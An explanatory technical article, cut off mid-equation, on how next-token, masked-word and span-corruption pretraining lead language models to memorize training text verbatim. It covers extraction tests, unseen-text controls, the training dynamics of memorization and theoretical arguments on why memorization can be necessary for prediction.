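# Why next-word and masked-word pretraining lead language models to memorize text verbatim

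## The training objectives, and what counts as verbatim memorization

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one by taking a large body of writing, hiding words in it, and adjusting a neural network until it gives the hidden words high probability. GPT-style models, the family behind most chatbots, learn to predict each word from the words before it. BERT and T5 learn to fill gaps using the text on both sides. Both kinds of model pick up grammar, facts and style this way, but they can also learn to reproduce pieces of the training text word for word, such as software licences, passages of books or a person's phone number. Researchers call this verbatim memorization, and it raises privacy and copyright problems. How much the training method contributes to it depends on which predictions the method scores and on what researchers accept as evidence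 of memorization.

### Tokens, pretraining and the loss

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The language model BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), for example, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. For every position it has to predict, a model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one.

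Pretraining is the first and usually by far the largest stage of training. It needs no human labelling, because the correct prediction for a hidden token is the original token. Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, and recent models train on trillions of tokens. Later stages, such as training a model to follow instructions, start from the pretrained network.

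The model is trained to minimize cross-entropy loss, which for one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. A model that spread its probability evenly over BERT's 30,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.3 on every token. Only the true token's probability enters the formula, so a sensible synonym gets no credit. The loss for a batch of text is the average over the tokens whose predictions count on that pass. An optimizer then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower this average, and the process repeats with the next batch.

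### What each objective hides and scores

Next-token prediction scores every token in the text. For a passage of $T$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_T$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{next}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where the vertical bar reads "given". The network's design blocks any flow of information from later positions to earlier ones, so a single pass over the passage yields all $T$ predictions without giving away any answers. Multiplying the $T$ probabilities together gives the model's probability for the passage as a whole.

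Masked-word prediction hides a random set of positions $M$ and scores only those:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the passage with the chosen positions blanked out, and the network can use all of it, to the left and right of each chosen position. Devlin and colleagues chose 15% of positions. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% unchanged, because the mask token does not appear when developers later adapt the model to a task. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) tried rates from 20% to 50%. They write the two losses in much the same notation as here, but as sums instead of averages.

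Span corruption is the version that Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, devised for T5. They also dropped 15% of tokens, but replaced each run of consecutive dropped tokens with a single gap marker. One half of the network, the encoder, reads the gapped text. The other half, the decoder, writes out the missing runs from left to right, each after its own marker. If $y_1$ to $y_U$ is the sequence the decoder should write, the loss is

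$$L_{\text{span}} = -\frac{1}{U}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\log p(y_u \mid y_1,\dots,y_{u-1},\tilde{x})$$

Raffel and colleagues illustrate their objectives with the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week.", which makes eleven tokens counting the full stop. Suppose that chance picks "for", "inviting" and "last" for hiding. (That is more than 15%, but a sentence this short would otherwise lose only one or two words.)

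| Objective | What the model has to work from | Scored tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | For each token, only the words to its left | All eleven |
| Masked-word prediction | Thank you □ □ me to your party □ week . | "for", "inviting", "last" |
| Span corruption | Thank you (gap 1) me to your party (gap 2) week . | (gap 1) for inviting (gap 2) last (end marker) |

Suppose a model must predict "inviting" in the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." Under next-token prediction, it can use only "Thank you for". Under masked-word prediction, it can use later words such as "party" and "week", but not "for", which is also masked. Under span corruption, it can use the unmasked text on both sides and also "for", because during training the decoder receives the true tokens that precede the one it must predict.

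Masked diffusion models generate text through masked-word prediction. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) drew a masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1 for each training passage, computed the loss only on the masked tokens, and weighted it by $1/t$. Their model generates an answer by starting with every token masked and filling them in over several steps. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) used the same loss to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens.

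Fill-in-the-middle training keeps next-token prediction but rearranges the documents. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) cut documents into three pieces at random and moved the middle piece to the end. The model therefore predicts the middle after seeing both the beginning and the ending, and all three pieces still count in the loss. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3, StarCoder and Code Llama among the systems that can fill in the middle.

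### What verbatim memorization is

A model has memorized a passage verbatim if it can reproduce the passage exactly but could not have done so without training on the passage, its copies or its near-copies. Copies matter because a model that never trained on a particular web page may still reproduce the software licence at the bottom of it if its training data included many other pages with the same licence.

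Knowing a fact is different from memorizing text verbatim. A model that names Canberra as the capital of Australia may have been trained on thousands of differently worded sentences stating that fact, yet be unable to recite any of them. The two are the same only when a fact has a single form of words or digits, as a phone number does.

Overfitting is also different from memorization, though people often use the words interchangeably. A model overfits when its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on new text rises. Both losses are averages over a lot of text, whereas memorization concerns individual passages. A model could memorize several thousand passages while its loss on new text kept falling, because so few passages barely change either average. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues write in *How much more extraction risk do we find* that memorization may indicate overfitting.

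A match with a training document is not evidence of memorization when anyone could continue the text. For example, a model given "41, 42, 43, 44" can produce "45, 46, 47" by counting, even if that sequence also appears in a training document.

The most direct way to apply the definition is to retrain the model without the passage and compare the two models. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that definitions of this kind require training hundreds or thousands of models, which is impractical at current model sizes. Researchers mostly test a finished model instead.

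### Prefix tests and fill-in tests

In the prefix test, a researcher gives the model the first part of a passage from its training data and lets it continue by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. The passage counts as extractable if the output matches the true continuation exactly. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a training text that contains "My phone number is 555-6789". A model passes if it is given the first four words and continues with the right digits. Their experiments used continuations of 50 tokens, about 25 words, and prefixes of up to 450 tokens. According to Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 50 tokens is now the shortest output that the field tends to accept as evidence. Settings still vary, and von Arx and Dieudonné use a prefix of 100 tokens and a continuation of 32.

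Testing with greedy decoding takes little compute and is repeatable, but it can miss memorized text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the training data of Pythia 12B, an open model. The model got the first 36 tokens of the continuation right. At the next position the true token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose the top-ranked token and the output diverged from the passage. Had it chosen the true token, every remaining token in the passage would have ranked first. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues report that Llama 1 13B failed the greedy test on a passage from *The Great Gatsby* over one punctuation mark, an ellipsis in place of a full stop.

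The probabilistic form of the test avoids this by asking how likely the exact continuation is. If a passage $z$ has a prefix of $a$ tokens and a continuation of $k$ tokens, the chance of producing that continuation in one try is

$$p_z = \prod_{i=a+1}^{a+k} p(z_i \mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1})$$

with each probability taken under whatever sampling rule the researcher has chosen. Nobody has to generate anything to find it. The researcher feeds in the prefix and the true continuation together, reads off the probability of each true token, and multiplies. When the model samples from its full distribution, minus the logarithm of $p_z$ is the next-token loss summed over the continuation, so this test and the training objective measure the same quantity.

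From $p_z$ follows the number of tries. All of $n$ independent tries fail with probability $(1-p_z)^n$, so the chance of at least one success reaches $p$ when

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

For the Pythia passage, Hayes and colleagues found $p_z$ to be 16.2% when the model sampled from its 40 most probable tokens at each step. A user would need about six tries on average to extract the passage, and 17 for a 95% chance of extracting it at least once, but the greedy test counts it as not extracted.

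A fixed cut-off for $p_z$ requires a higher average probability per token for longer continuations. Von Arx and Dieudonné count a continuation as extractable if $p_z$ is at least 0.1%. That requires an average (geometric mean) of about 81% per token over 32 tokens and about 87% over 50.

T5 learned to fill gaps in text, so it has no natural way to continue a prefix. Carlini and colleagues instead removed a random 15% of the tokens from a training passage and counted the passage as memorized only if the model restored all of them. For a 200-token passage, the model had to restore 30 tokens with the other 170 visible. The researchers tried one random pattern of gaps per passage and acknowledge that another pattern could have changed the result.

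Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, generalize the prefix test, in which the hidden tokens are always the last ones. Their version hides any chosen set of positions and measures the chance that the model restores all of them. For a diffusion model, this chance also depends on the order in which it fills the masks and how many it fills per step. Luo and colleagues deal with the varying order by averaging $p_z$ over several runs.

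Pass rates from fill-in tests and prefix tests are not directly comparable, even when papers call both results "memorization". A model restoring 30 scattered tokens has visible text on both sides of most gaps, which narrows the choice, while a model generating 50 consecutive tokens from a prefix has no later text to use.

### Why a test needs text the model never saw

All these tests check only whether the output matches the passage, but the definition also requires that the model would have failed without training on it. To test this second condition, researchers use an unseen-text control. They run the same test on comparable text that the model never trained on, or on a comparable model that never trained on the passage, and count how often the output still matches.

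Carlini and colleagues ran their prefix test on GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset from the GPT-Neo models they were studying. GPT-2 still completed about 6% of the passages exactly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages it completed were largely number sequences, repetitions of a few tokens, and common phrases.

A deliberately absurd test shows why measuring memorization requires a comparison with text the model hasn't trained on. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave an instruction-following version of OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public, the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia entry and told it to repeat them. It did so exactly for 70.1% of 3,000 entries from the training data. The rate was 70.6% for 3,000 entries from after training ended, which shows that the model was copying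 its prompt in both cases.

A test that researchers have actually proposed has the same fault. It counts a text as memorized if a computer search can find a prompt, shorter than the text, that makes the model produce it. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues applied the test to Llama 2 13B with a somewhat relaxed success condition, a famous line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky counted as memorized. So did a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

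Even in an ordinary prefix test, short continuations can make predictable text look memorized. The same researchers took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from later entries, which the model had not seen. With 10-token continuations, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, while the baseline derived from the unseen passages was 1.84%. Predictability alone would therefore produce about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so there were fewer matches, but nearly all of them were due to memorization.

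Researchers can also use controls, passages the model did not see in training, to set the threshold for $p_z$ instead of picking a round number such as 0.1%. They compute $p_z$ for $N$ unseen passages and choose a tolerable false-alarm rate $\alpha$. A training passage then counts as memorized only if its $p_z$ exceeds the $K$-th highest value among the unseen passages, where $K$ is $\alpha(N+1)$ rounded down. With 5,000 unseen passages and a tolerance of 0.1%, $K$ is 5. The false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$ only if the unseen passages resemble the tested ones in source, format and length, so that the two groups differ only in whether the model was trained on them.

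Text that a model has not been trained on is hard to find. To calibrate a test on *The Hunger Games*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used a novel by the same author that came out after Llama 3.1's training. That novel repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly been trained on, so they removed those passages. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a more direct control, in which researchers trained a second version of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after replacing the training sequences that contained memorized passages. Given the first 25 tokens of each removed passage, the new model still reproduced the next 25 exactly for a significant fraction of them. Near-copies left elsewhere in the data may account for some of this, an objection that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues raise against similar findings. A 25-token continuation is also fairly short. Either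 way, a researcher who tested only the original model would have attributed all of those completions to the removed passages.

Careful controls also identify memorized passages that nobody could extract in practice. For Llama 3.1 70B, controls using unseen books put the probability threshold for a 50-token continuation between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, depending on the book. A passage above the threshold has left some trace in the model, but at $p_z = 10^{-21}$ a user would need about $3\times10^{21}$ tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for passages that exceed the threshold and that the model will almost certainly produce within a realistic number of tries. For example, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* exceeded the threshold, but 12.3% was extractable within 100,000 tries. The smaller figure corresponds to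 verbatim memorization in the sense of an ability to reproduce a passage. It still depends on how the model is prompted, since a passage that fails the test after one prefix may come out after another.

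## How the loss rewards reciting text the model has seen

The loss formulas for next-token and masked-word prediction both imply that a model achieves the lowest possible loss on a training text by reciting it. However, developers never train a large model all the way to that loss. The claim is also weakest for passages that occur only once in training.

### Why a lookup table gets the best training score

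The loss counts only the probability the model gives to the true token, so a model scores best on a training text when it gives every true token a probability of 1. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) traces memorization to this property.

A model can be that confident everywhere only if the training text never continues the same context in two different ways, but short contexts often have several continuations. Suppose four documents open with "The weather today is", and three continue with "sunny" and one with "cold". A model minimizes its average loss on those four next tokens by assigning a probability of 75% to "sunny" and 25% to "cold". That minimum is 0.56 nats, the unit of loss when using the natural logarithm.

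Long contexts rarely have more than one continuation in the training data, because they rarely occur twice. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) indexed 360 billion tokens of the Pile, a public training corpus. For each position in documents outside the index, it then found the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that also occurred in the indexed text. The median run was six tokens long, and at more than half of the positions the run had only one continuation in the indexed text. Most contexts in training are hundreds or thousands of tokens long, so they recur almost only where someone has copied the passage, and the copy usually continues the same way.

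The consequence is easiest to see if the training tokens are grouped by context, as in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024). Let $\hat p(c)$ be the share of scored tokens that have context $c$, and $\hat p(v \mid c)$ the share of those for which the true token is $v$. A model $q$ then has the average loss

$$L(q) = -\sum_c \hat p(c)\sum_v \hat p(v\mid c)\,\log q(v\mid c)$$

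The training loss is smallest when the model's predicted probability $q(v\mid c)$ equals $\hat p(v\mid c)$, the frequency with which token $v$ follows context $c$ in the training data, for every context. This minimum is the entropy of the training data, meaning the uncertainty about the next token given the context. A context with only one continuation adds nothing to this minimum. The model with the lowest training loss is therefore a lookup table that finds the context in the training data and returns whatever followed it there.

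Real models can approach this minimum but never reach it. They turn raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which never outputs exactly 1, and *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) proves that the loss approaches the minimum only as the scores grow without limit. However well a model predicts a passage, it can still lower its loss a little by raising the probability of the passage's words.

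The same reasoning applies when the context includes text after the token. In masked-word prediction, the context is a passage with gaps. When 85% of a long passage is visible, the visible text nearly always identifies the passage, so a table of training passages could fill every gap. The same is true of span corruption. Masked diffusion training is a partial exception, because at masking rates close to 100% too little text is visible to identify the passage, and even a perfect table would have to spread its probability over all the passages that fit.

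The table would also be enormous. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, found that the number of parameters a model needs to match an arbitrary set of next-token distributions is roughly the number of distinct contexts times the vocabulary size. They proved that a transformer, the type of network in nearly all current language models, can do this with one layer and about that many parameters, and in a small experiment they trained such a network down to the entropy bound. For 100 billion distinct contexts and a vocabulary of 30,000, that is $3\times10^{15}$ parameters. A table with one answer per context needs far less, since it stores one token per context instead of 30,000 probabilities. Even so, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 12 trillion tokens has 1,500 training tokens for every parameter. It can store only a small part of its training text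 exactly, and the lookup-table argument does not determine which part.

### The best predictor of new text

Developers want a low loss on new text, but the model that minimizes that loss differs from the one that minimizes the loss on the training text. Suppose new text comes from a true distribution $p^*$, which gives the probability of each continuation across everything people might write. The expected loss on new text is lowest when the model's distribution $q$ equals $p^*$.

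The two minimizers differ most on details that nobody could work out from the context. After "My phone number is 555-", the true distribution is spread almost evenly over 10,000 possible endings, so the ideal predictor has a loss of about 9.2 nats on the last four digits. If the training data contain that context once, followed by "6789", the lookup table gives those digits a probability of 1 and has zero loss. On a new document with a different phone number, the table gives the true digits a probability of zero, and its loss is infinite.

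The index that Liu and colleagues built is in effect a lookup table that falls back on the longest run it contains when a context is unfamiliar. On new documents, it gave the true next token a probability above one half 47% of the time. Where the run had only one continuation in the corpus, that continuation was correct 75% of the time. This is good for pure lookup, but in the other quarter of those cases the index gave the true token a probability of zero, and a single zero makes the average loss infinite. The researchers computed a loss only for the index combined with a neural model.

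Most of what a language model learns, such as grammar, common facts and the conventions of a genre, lowers the loss on both training text and new text. The two objectives differ on the details of individual passages, where storing the exact words always lowers the loss on the training text but may not lower it on new text.

The loss on a token depends only on the probability the model gave it, not on how the model arrived at that probability. If a model gives "York" a probability of 0.98 after "She moved to New", the loss on that token is 0.02, whether the model learned the name from thousands of documents or is reciting the one document that contains this sentence. Models often combine general knowledge and recitation within the same passage. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) compared pairs of models that differed only in whether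 certain passages were in their training data. In passages that one model had memorized, the other, which had never trained on them, also predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens correctly.

### What one memorized passage is worth

A model might have a loss of 3 nats per token on a 50-token passage, or 150 nats in total. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the true tokens is then about 5%. If the model memorizes the passage and gives each true token a probability of 0.999, the total loss drops to 0.05 nats. The table covers the range between these two losses. Its last column gives the size of the gradient on the true token's raw score, which is $1-p$ when the token's probability is $p$.

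| Probability of each true token | Loss on the passage (nats) | Chance of reciting all 50 tokens in one try | Gradient per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 150 | about $10^{-65}$ | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 34.7 | about $10^{-15}$ | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.5% | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.001 |

Nearly all of the reduction in loss comes before the passage is easy to extract. When each token has a probability of 0.9, the model has removed 145 of the 150 nats but would recite the passage only about once in 200 tries. Removing almost all of the remaining 5 nats raises that chance to 95%, but the gradient is small by then. Hans and colleagues calculate that even a probability of 0.999 per token gives only a 77% chance of reciting a 256-token continuation.

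If the passage occurs 100 times in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, memorizing it saves about 15,000 nats in total. This lowers the average loss by $1.5\times10^{-7}$ nats per token, which is too small a change to see on a training curve.

The optimizer works on one batch at a time rather than on the average loss over the whole corpus, so a passage's rarity doesn't weaken its gradient in the batches where it appears. The gradient for each token depends on how much probability the model gave that token. If a 50-token passage appears in 100 batches, then in each of them its tokens affect the parameters as much as any other 50 tokens with the same probabilities. They make up a tiny part of the batch (about one part in 40,000 for the Pythia models, whose batches hold 2 million tokens), but so does every other passage of that length. Their effect weakens only as the model comes to predict the passage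 well.

### Text that occurs only once

The lookup-table argument assumes that the model is scored on a fixed set of training data again and again, but developers have often trained large models in a single pass. In a single pass, the model predicts a passage before the update that could store it. If the passage never comes back, storing it can't reduce any later loss.

If no text repeats, every batch is new to the model, so the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text. On average, the updates then move the model towards the true distribution of text rather than towards a lookup table of the training data. The model may still retain something of a passage it has seen only once, because the update raises the probability of that passage's tokens, but this is a side effect of learning from the passage.

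When a passage repeats, the loss rewards the model for having retained it. The first occurrence changes the model's parameters, and whatever remains of that change lowers the loss when the passage appears again. If a passage appears 100 times, the last 99 occurrences can benefit in this way. The optimizer makes the same update whether or not a passage will appear again, but when it does, the updates can add up.

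Models also often see the same passage more than once during training. Web text contains many copies of the same material, so even a single pass over a corpus usually repeats some passages. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that most large language models went through their data once before 2024, but developers now often repeat their best data because there is not enough of it. The paper cites OLMo 3, whose developers capped repetition at four to seven passes depending on the domain, and Phi-4, which improved with up to 12 passes over synthetic text.

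Zuo and colleagues measured how much a model retains of text that occurs only once. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text without repeats. At various points in training, they compared the model's loss on text it had already seen with its loss on text still to come. The loss was lower on the text it had seen, and the difference was greatest for text from about 150 million tokens earlier. The difference shrank substantially for text between 1 and 5 billion tokens back and was close to zero beyond that. The pattern was the same after 20 billion tokens of training as after 500 billion, so at any point this small model had a measurable trace of roughly the latest 5 billion tokens, or 1% of the full training data. A lower loss is a much weaker sign of memorization than verbatim recall, and the researchers distinguish the two.

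A similar result holds for models up to 3.9 billion parameters. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) measured finished models' loss on each batch of their own training data, in the original order. On early batches, the loss was about the same as on unseen text. It was lowest on batches from later in training, though often not the very last ones.

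Much of this comes from the optimizer. With AdamW, the one most developers use, each step also shrinks all the parameters slightly, which is known as weight decay. As a result, the final parameters are a weighted average of all the updates. The weight on the update from step $i$ of $T$ is

$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at that step, which controls the size of the update, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. Early updates fade because many later steps have shrunk them. The last updates count for little if the developer has lowered the learning rate almost to zero by then. Bergsma and colleagues found that these weights predict the shape of the curve well once they add a correction for early training, when the rest of the network is still changing so much that an update soon stops being useful even for its own batch.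 The dip in the curve was also shallower for models that trained on more tokens per parameter.

### How updates build up a passage and wear it away

The same rise and fall occurs for individual passages. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the training of partly trained OLMo models and inserted invented passages, such as an account of the government of Mars. After every step they measured the probability of a short phrase from the passage. This probability jumped as soon as the model had trained on the passage and kept rising for some steps, because AdamW carries part of each update into the next ones. It then declined as training continued on other text. The share of the gain that remained fell with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between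 steps 100 and 1,000.

When the researchers inserted a passage ten times, 100 steps apart, each gain added to what remained of the last one, so the probability climbed. This suggests that the spacing of repeats matters as well as their number. If the gap between two occurrences is long enough for the whole gain to disappear, the gains may never accumulate. Chang and colleagues estimate that the gap at which this happens, measured in training tokens, was dozens of times shorter when they cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128. Each gain was larger with the smaller batches but faded faster.

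A model can assign a phrase a higher probability without being able to recite the passage it comes from. In 2024, Huang and colleagues measured recitation directly by inserting passages into the training of Pythia models that were already partly trained. The passages came from web pages newer than the models' training data. To test a single exposure, they put a passage into one batch, trained for another 200 steps, and checked every 10 steps how many tokens the model could recite from any part of it. Recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure. Even at the peak, with batches of 128 sequences, the 6.9-billion-parameter model recited only about 12 tokens on average. When the researchers shuffled a passage's tokens into random order, it recited about 5.

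These conditions favored memorization. The learning rate was about twice the one used at that stage of Pythia's pretraining, and the batches and sequences were much smaller, so the passage made up a larger share of its batch. The researchers concluded that a model with fewer than 6.9 billion parameters is extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage from one exposure in pretraining. In their other experiments, they inserted each passage 20 times for a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 40 times for a 160-million-parameter model. At those counts the models recited longer stretches, and the larger model recited more despite half as many exposures. In 2026, von Arx and Dieudonné reached a compatible result when they trained 3-billion-parameter models from scratch on book excerpts repeated between 1 and 128 times and found that verbatim extraction took a non-trivial number of repetitions.

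Huang and colleagues also found that models taken from later in training memorized more, while Chang and colleagues found that the gain from one exposure did not grow as training progressed. These findings may both hold because the two groups measured different things. A model from later in training already predicts ordinary text better, so an equal gain may be enough to make more of the true tokens its top choice.

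What wears the gains away is the subject of Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They work with the change in a passage's loss over one training step and split it into a sum, with one term for each source of change in the parameters:

$$\ell(\theta_{s+1};x)-\ell(\theta_s;x) = -\sum_{\rho}\lVert\Phi_s(x)\rVert\,\lVert u_s^{\rho}\rVert\cos(\Phi_s(x),u_s^{\rho})$$

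Here $\ell(\theta_s;x)$ is the loss on passage $x$ with the parameters at step $s$, and $\Phi_s(x)$ is the gradient of that loss, averaged over the step. Each $u_s^{\rho}$ is the part of the update from one source, such as a training sequence, weight decay or the carry-over from earlier updates. If the cosine, or alignment, is positive, the source lowers the loss on the passage. If it is negative, the source weakens what the model has stored.

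The researchers applied this to Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they compared 64 passages it could recite at the end of training with 64 it could not. Half of each set had more than five copies in the training data. In the 1-billion-parameter model, updates from memorized passages with many copies had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with the passage itself, compared with about 0.18 for passages the model did not memorize. From early in training, though, updates from all the other text were negatively aligned with these heavily copied passages, and so was weight decay. The rest of training kept overwriting the passages, and they survived because further copies kept restoring them. This erosion was weaker in larger models, which may partly explain why larger models memorize more.

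Memorization also began early. The loss on the heavily copied passages diverged from the loss on the comparison passages within the first 256 steps, less than 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model already ranked the true token first at more than 80% of positions in the memorized passages, nearly double the share in the others. A simple classifier using only the loss at step 10,000 predicted which passages the 1-billion-parameter model would memorize with 84% accuracy, and adding the alignment measures and the other terms raised this to 91%. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 77% with the loss alone and 88% with the combination. Larger models also have a low loss on much of the text they have not memorized, so for them a low loss is weaker evidence of memorization.

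These measurements have some weaknesses. Pythia's developers did not release the optimizer's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues left out the carry-over term and simulated updates at saved checkpoints instead of replaying the real ones. They also chose passages by whether the model had memorized them, which makes it hard to tell whether strong alignment causes memorization or only accompanies it. One experiment suggests a causal link. Setting as few as 0.002% of the 1-billion-parameter model's parameters to zero, chosen by the same method, stopped it from reciting the memorized passages and barely changed its loss on the others.

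Surprisingly, training on other text hardly eroded the model's memory of passages with five copies or fewer. The researchers suggest that the model stores these passages in parameters that other updates don't change. If so, a model could retain some passages after very few exposures.

A simpler explanation is that many of these passages are not really rare. Huang and colleagues examined low-frequency passages that Pythia 6.9B could recite and found that 54% followed a template with the variable part already in the prompt, and 21% were variants of other texts with different spacing, punctuation or wording. The rest were predictable sequences or combinations of common phrases. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026) came to a similar view. They trained a classifier to sort passages by the model's attention pattern, meaning which earlier tokens it draws on for each prediction.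 The classifier often confused rarely copied passages with heavily copied or template-like ones. It did much better when the researchers dropped the category for rarely copied passages and sorted recited passages only into those the model could mostly guess from the prompt and those it recalled.

Eichin and colleagues removed code and passages with repeated strings, which excludes many templates. But they counted only exact copies of a 32-token continuation, so a passage with dozens of slightly different versions in the training data could still be counted as rare. Near-copies would also explain the lack of erosion, since updates from them would reinforce the passage and offset the damage from other text.

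## Why a model that predicts well may need to store some text exactly

Reciting a passage lowers a model's loss on training text, but memorization can also be necessary for predicting new data well. Theoretical work since 2019 shows that for some kinds of data, every accurate learner has to store details of individual training examples, so better training could not remove this memorization without making predictions worse. The proofs concern simplified tasks, though, and none shows that a language model must be able to recite whole paragraphs.

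### Feldman's long-tail argument

The argument begins with Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), which is about classifiers, models that assign a label to each input, such as a species name to a photograph of a bird. Image classifiers often fit 95–100% of their training labels, including wrong ones, even when they label only 50–80% of new images correctly. Feldman wanted to know why fitting unusual or mislabeled examples doesn't reduce accuracy on new images.

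His explanation treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as one species seen from one angle. A few are common and many are rare, so a training set of $n$ examples contains many subpopulations that appear only once. If such a subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of all data, it is likely to come up again, and a learner that stored its label will then do better. If it is far rarer than that, the stored label is useless. A learner can't tell from a single example which case applies, so it has to store the useless labels along with the useful ones to get the benefit.

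In the basic version of the proof, each subpopulation is a single item. The learner doesn't know how frequent any particular item is, and for many items it can't work out the label from the other examples. The theorem bounds the error of any learning algorithm $A$ on new data:

$$\text{err}(A) \ge \text{opt} + \tau_1\,\mathbb{E}[m_1], \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

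Here opt is the lowest error any algorithm can achieve, $m_1$ is the number of items that appeared once in training and that $A$ still gets wrong, and $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen item. The factor $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of an item that appeared exactly once in $n$ draws, which is also the chance that the next test example is that item.

Feldman calculates this effect for $n = 50{,}000$ training examples drawn from 50,000 possible items, where the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Each example that appears only once adds at least $0.47/n$ to the error if the learner does not fit it. About 17% of the examples appear once, so not fitting them adds about 7 percentage points to an error that could have been as low as 15% (with ten equally common labels).

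The result holds even if some labels are wrong. The learner should store an observed label as long as it is more likely to be right than any other. This applies only to examples that are alone in their subpopulation. If there are many similar examples, the learner can tell from them that a label is wrong, and storing it can do harm. For realistic data such as photographs, where no two examples are identical, the proof also requires that fitting one example improves predictions on others from the same subpopulation.

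Some experiments support the idea that a model may need to memorize some examples to predict well. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorized examples from the training data of image classifiers lowered accuracy significantly. They also found many pairs of unusual but similar training and test images where the classifier needed the training image to classify the test image correctly. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) reports that in language tasks, too, removing the most memorized examples hurt performance more than removing examples at random.

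This argument concerns labels rather than whole inputs. Next-token prediction is a kind of classification in which each token of a passage is the label for the text before it, so a model that fitted every label in a unique passage could reproduce it. But a stored label improves prediction only if a similar context recurs with the same continuation. That is plausible for a rare name or a technical phrase, but much less so for an exact 50-token passage from somebody's blog.

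### A prediction task in which learners must store noise

In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) later proved a theorem that covers whole examples, using a simple version of next-symbol prediction. There are $N$ sources, each with a hidden string of $d$ random bits. A training example consists of a source's number, its string up to a random point, and the next bit as the label. Noise flips a small share of the bits. The learner then receives a new noisy beginning from one of the sources and must predict the next bit.

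When there are as many training examples as sources, about 37% of the sources appear exactly once. The learner has only one noisy example from each of these. The test may stop at any point in the string, so any bit of the example could be the answer. The learner therefore has to store every bit, including the flipped ones, because it can't distinguish them from the correct ones.

To measure what the model $M$ retains, Brown and colleagues imagine an observer who already knows the true distribution $P$, including every hidden string. What this observer doesn't know about the training set $X$ is mostly which bits the noise flipped, which is useless for prediction. The theorem concerns how much of this the observer could learn from the model:

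$$I(X;M\mid P) \ge (1-o(1))\,H(X_S\mid P)$$

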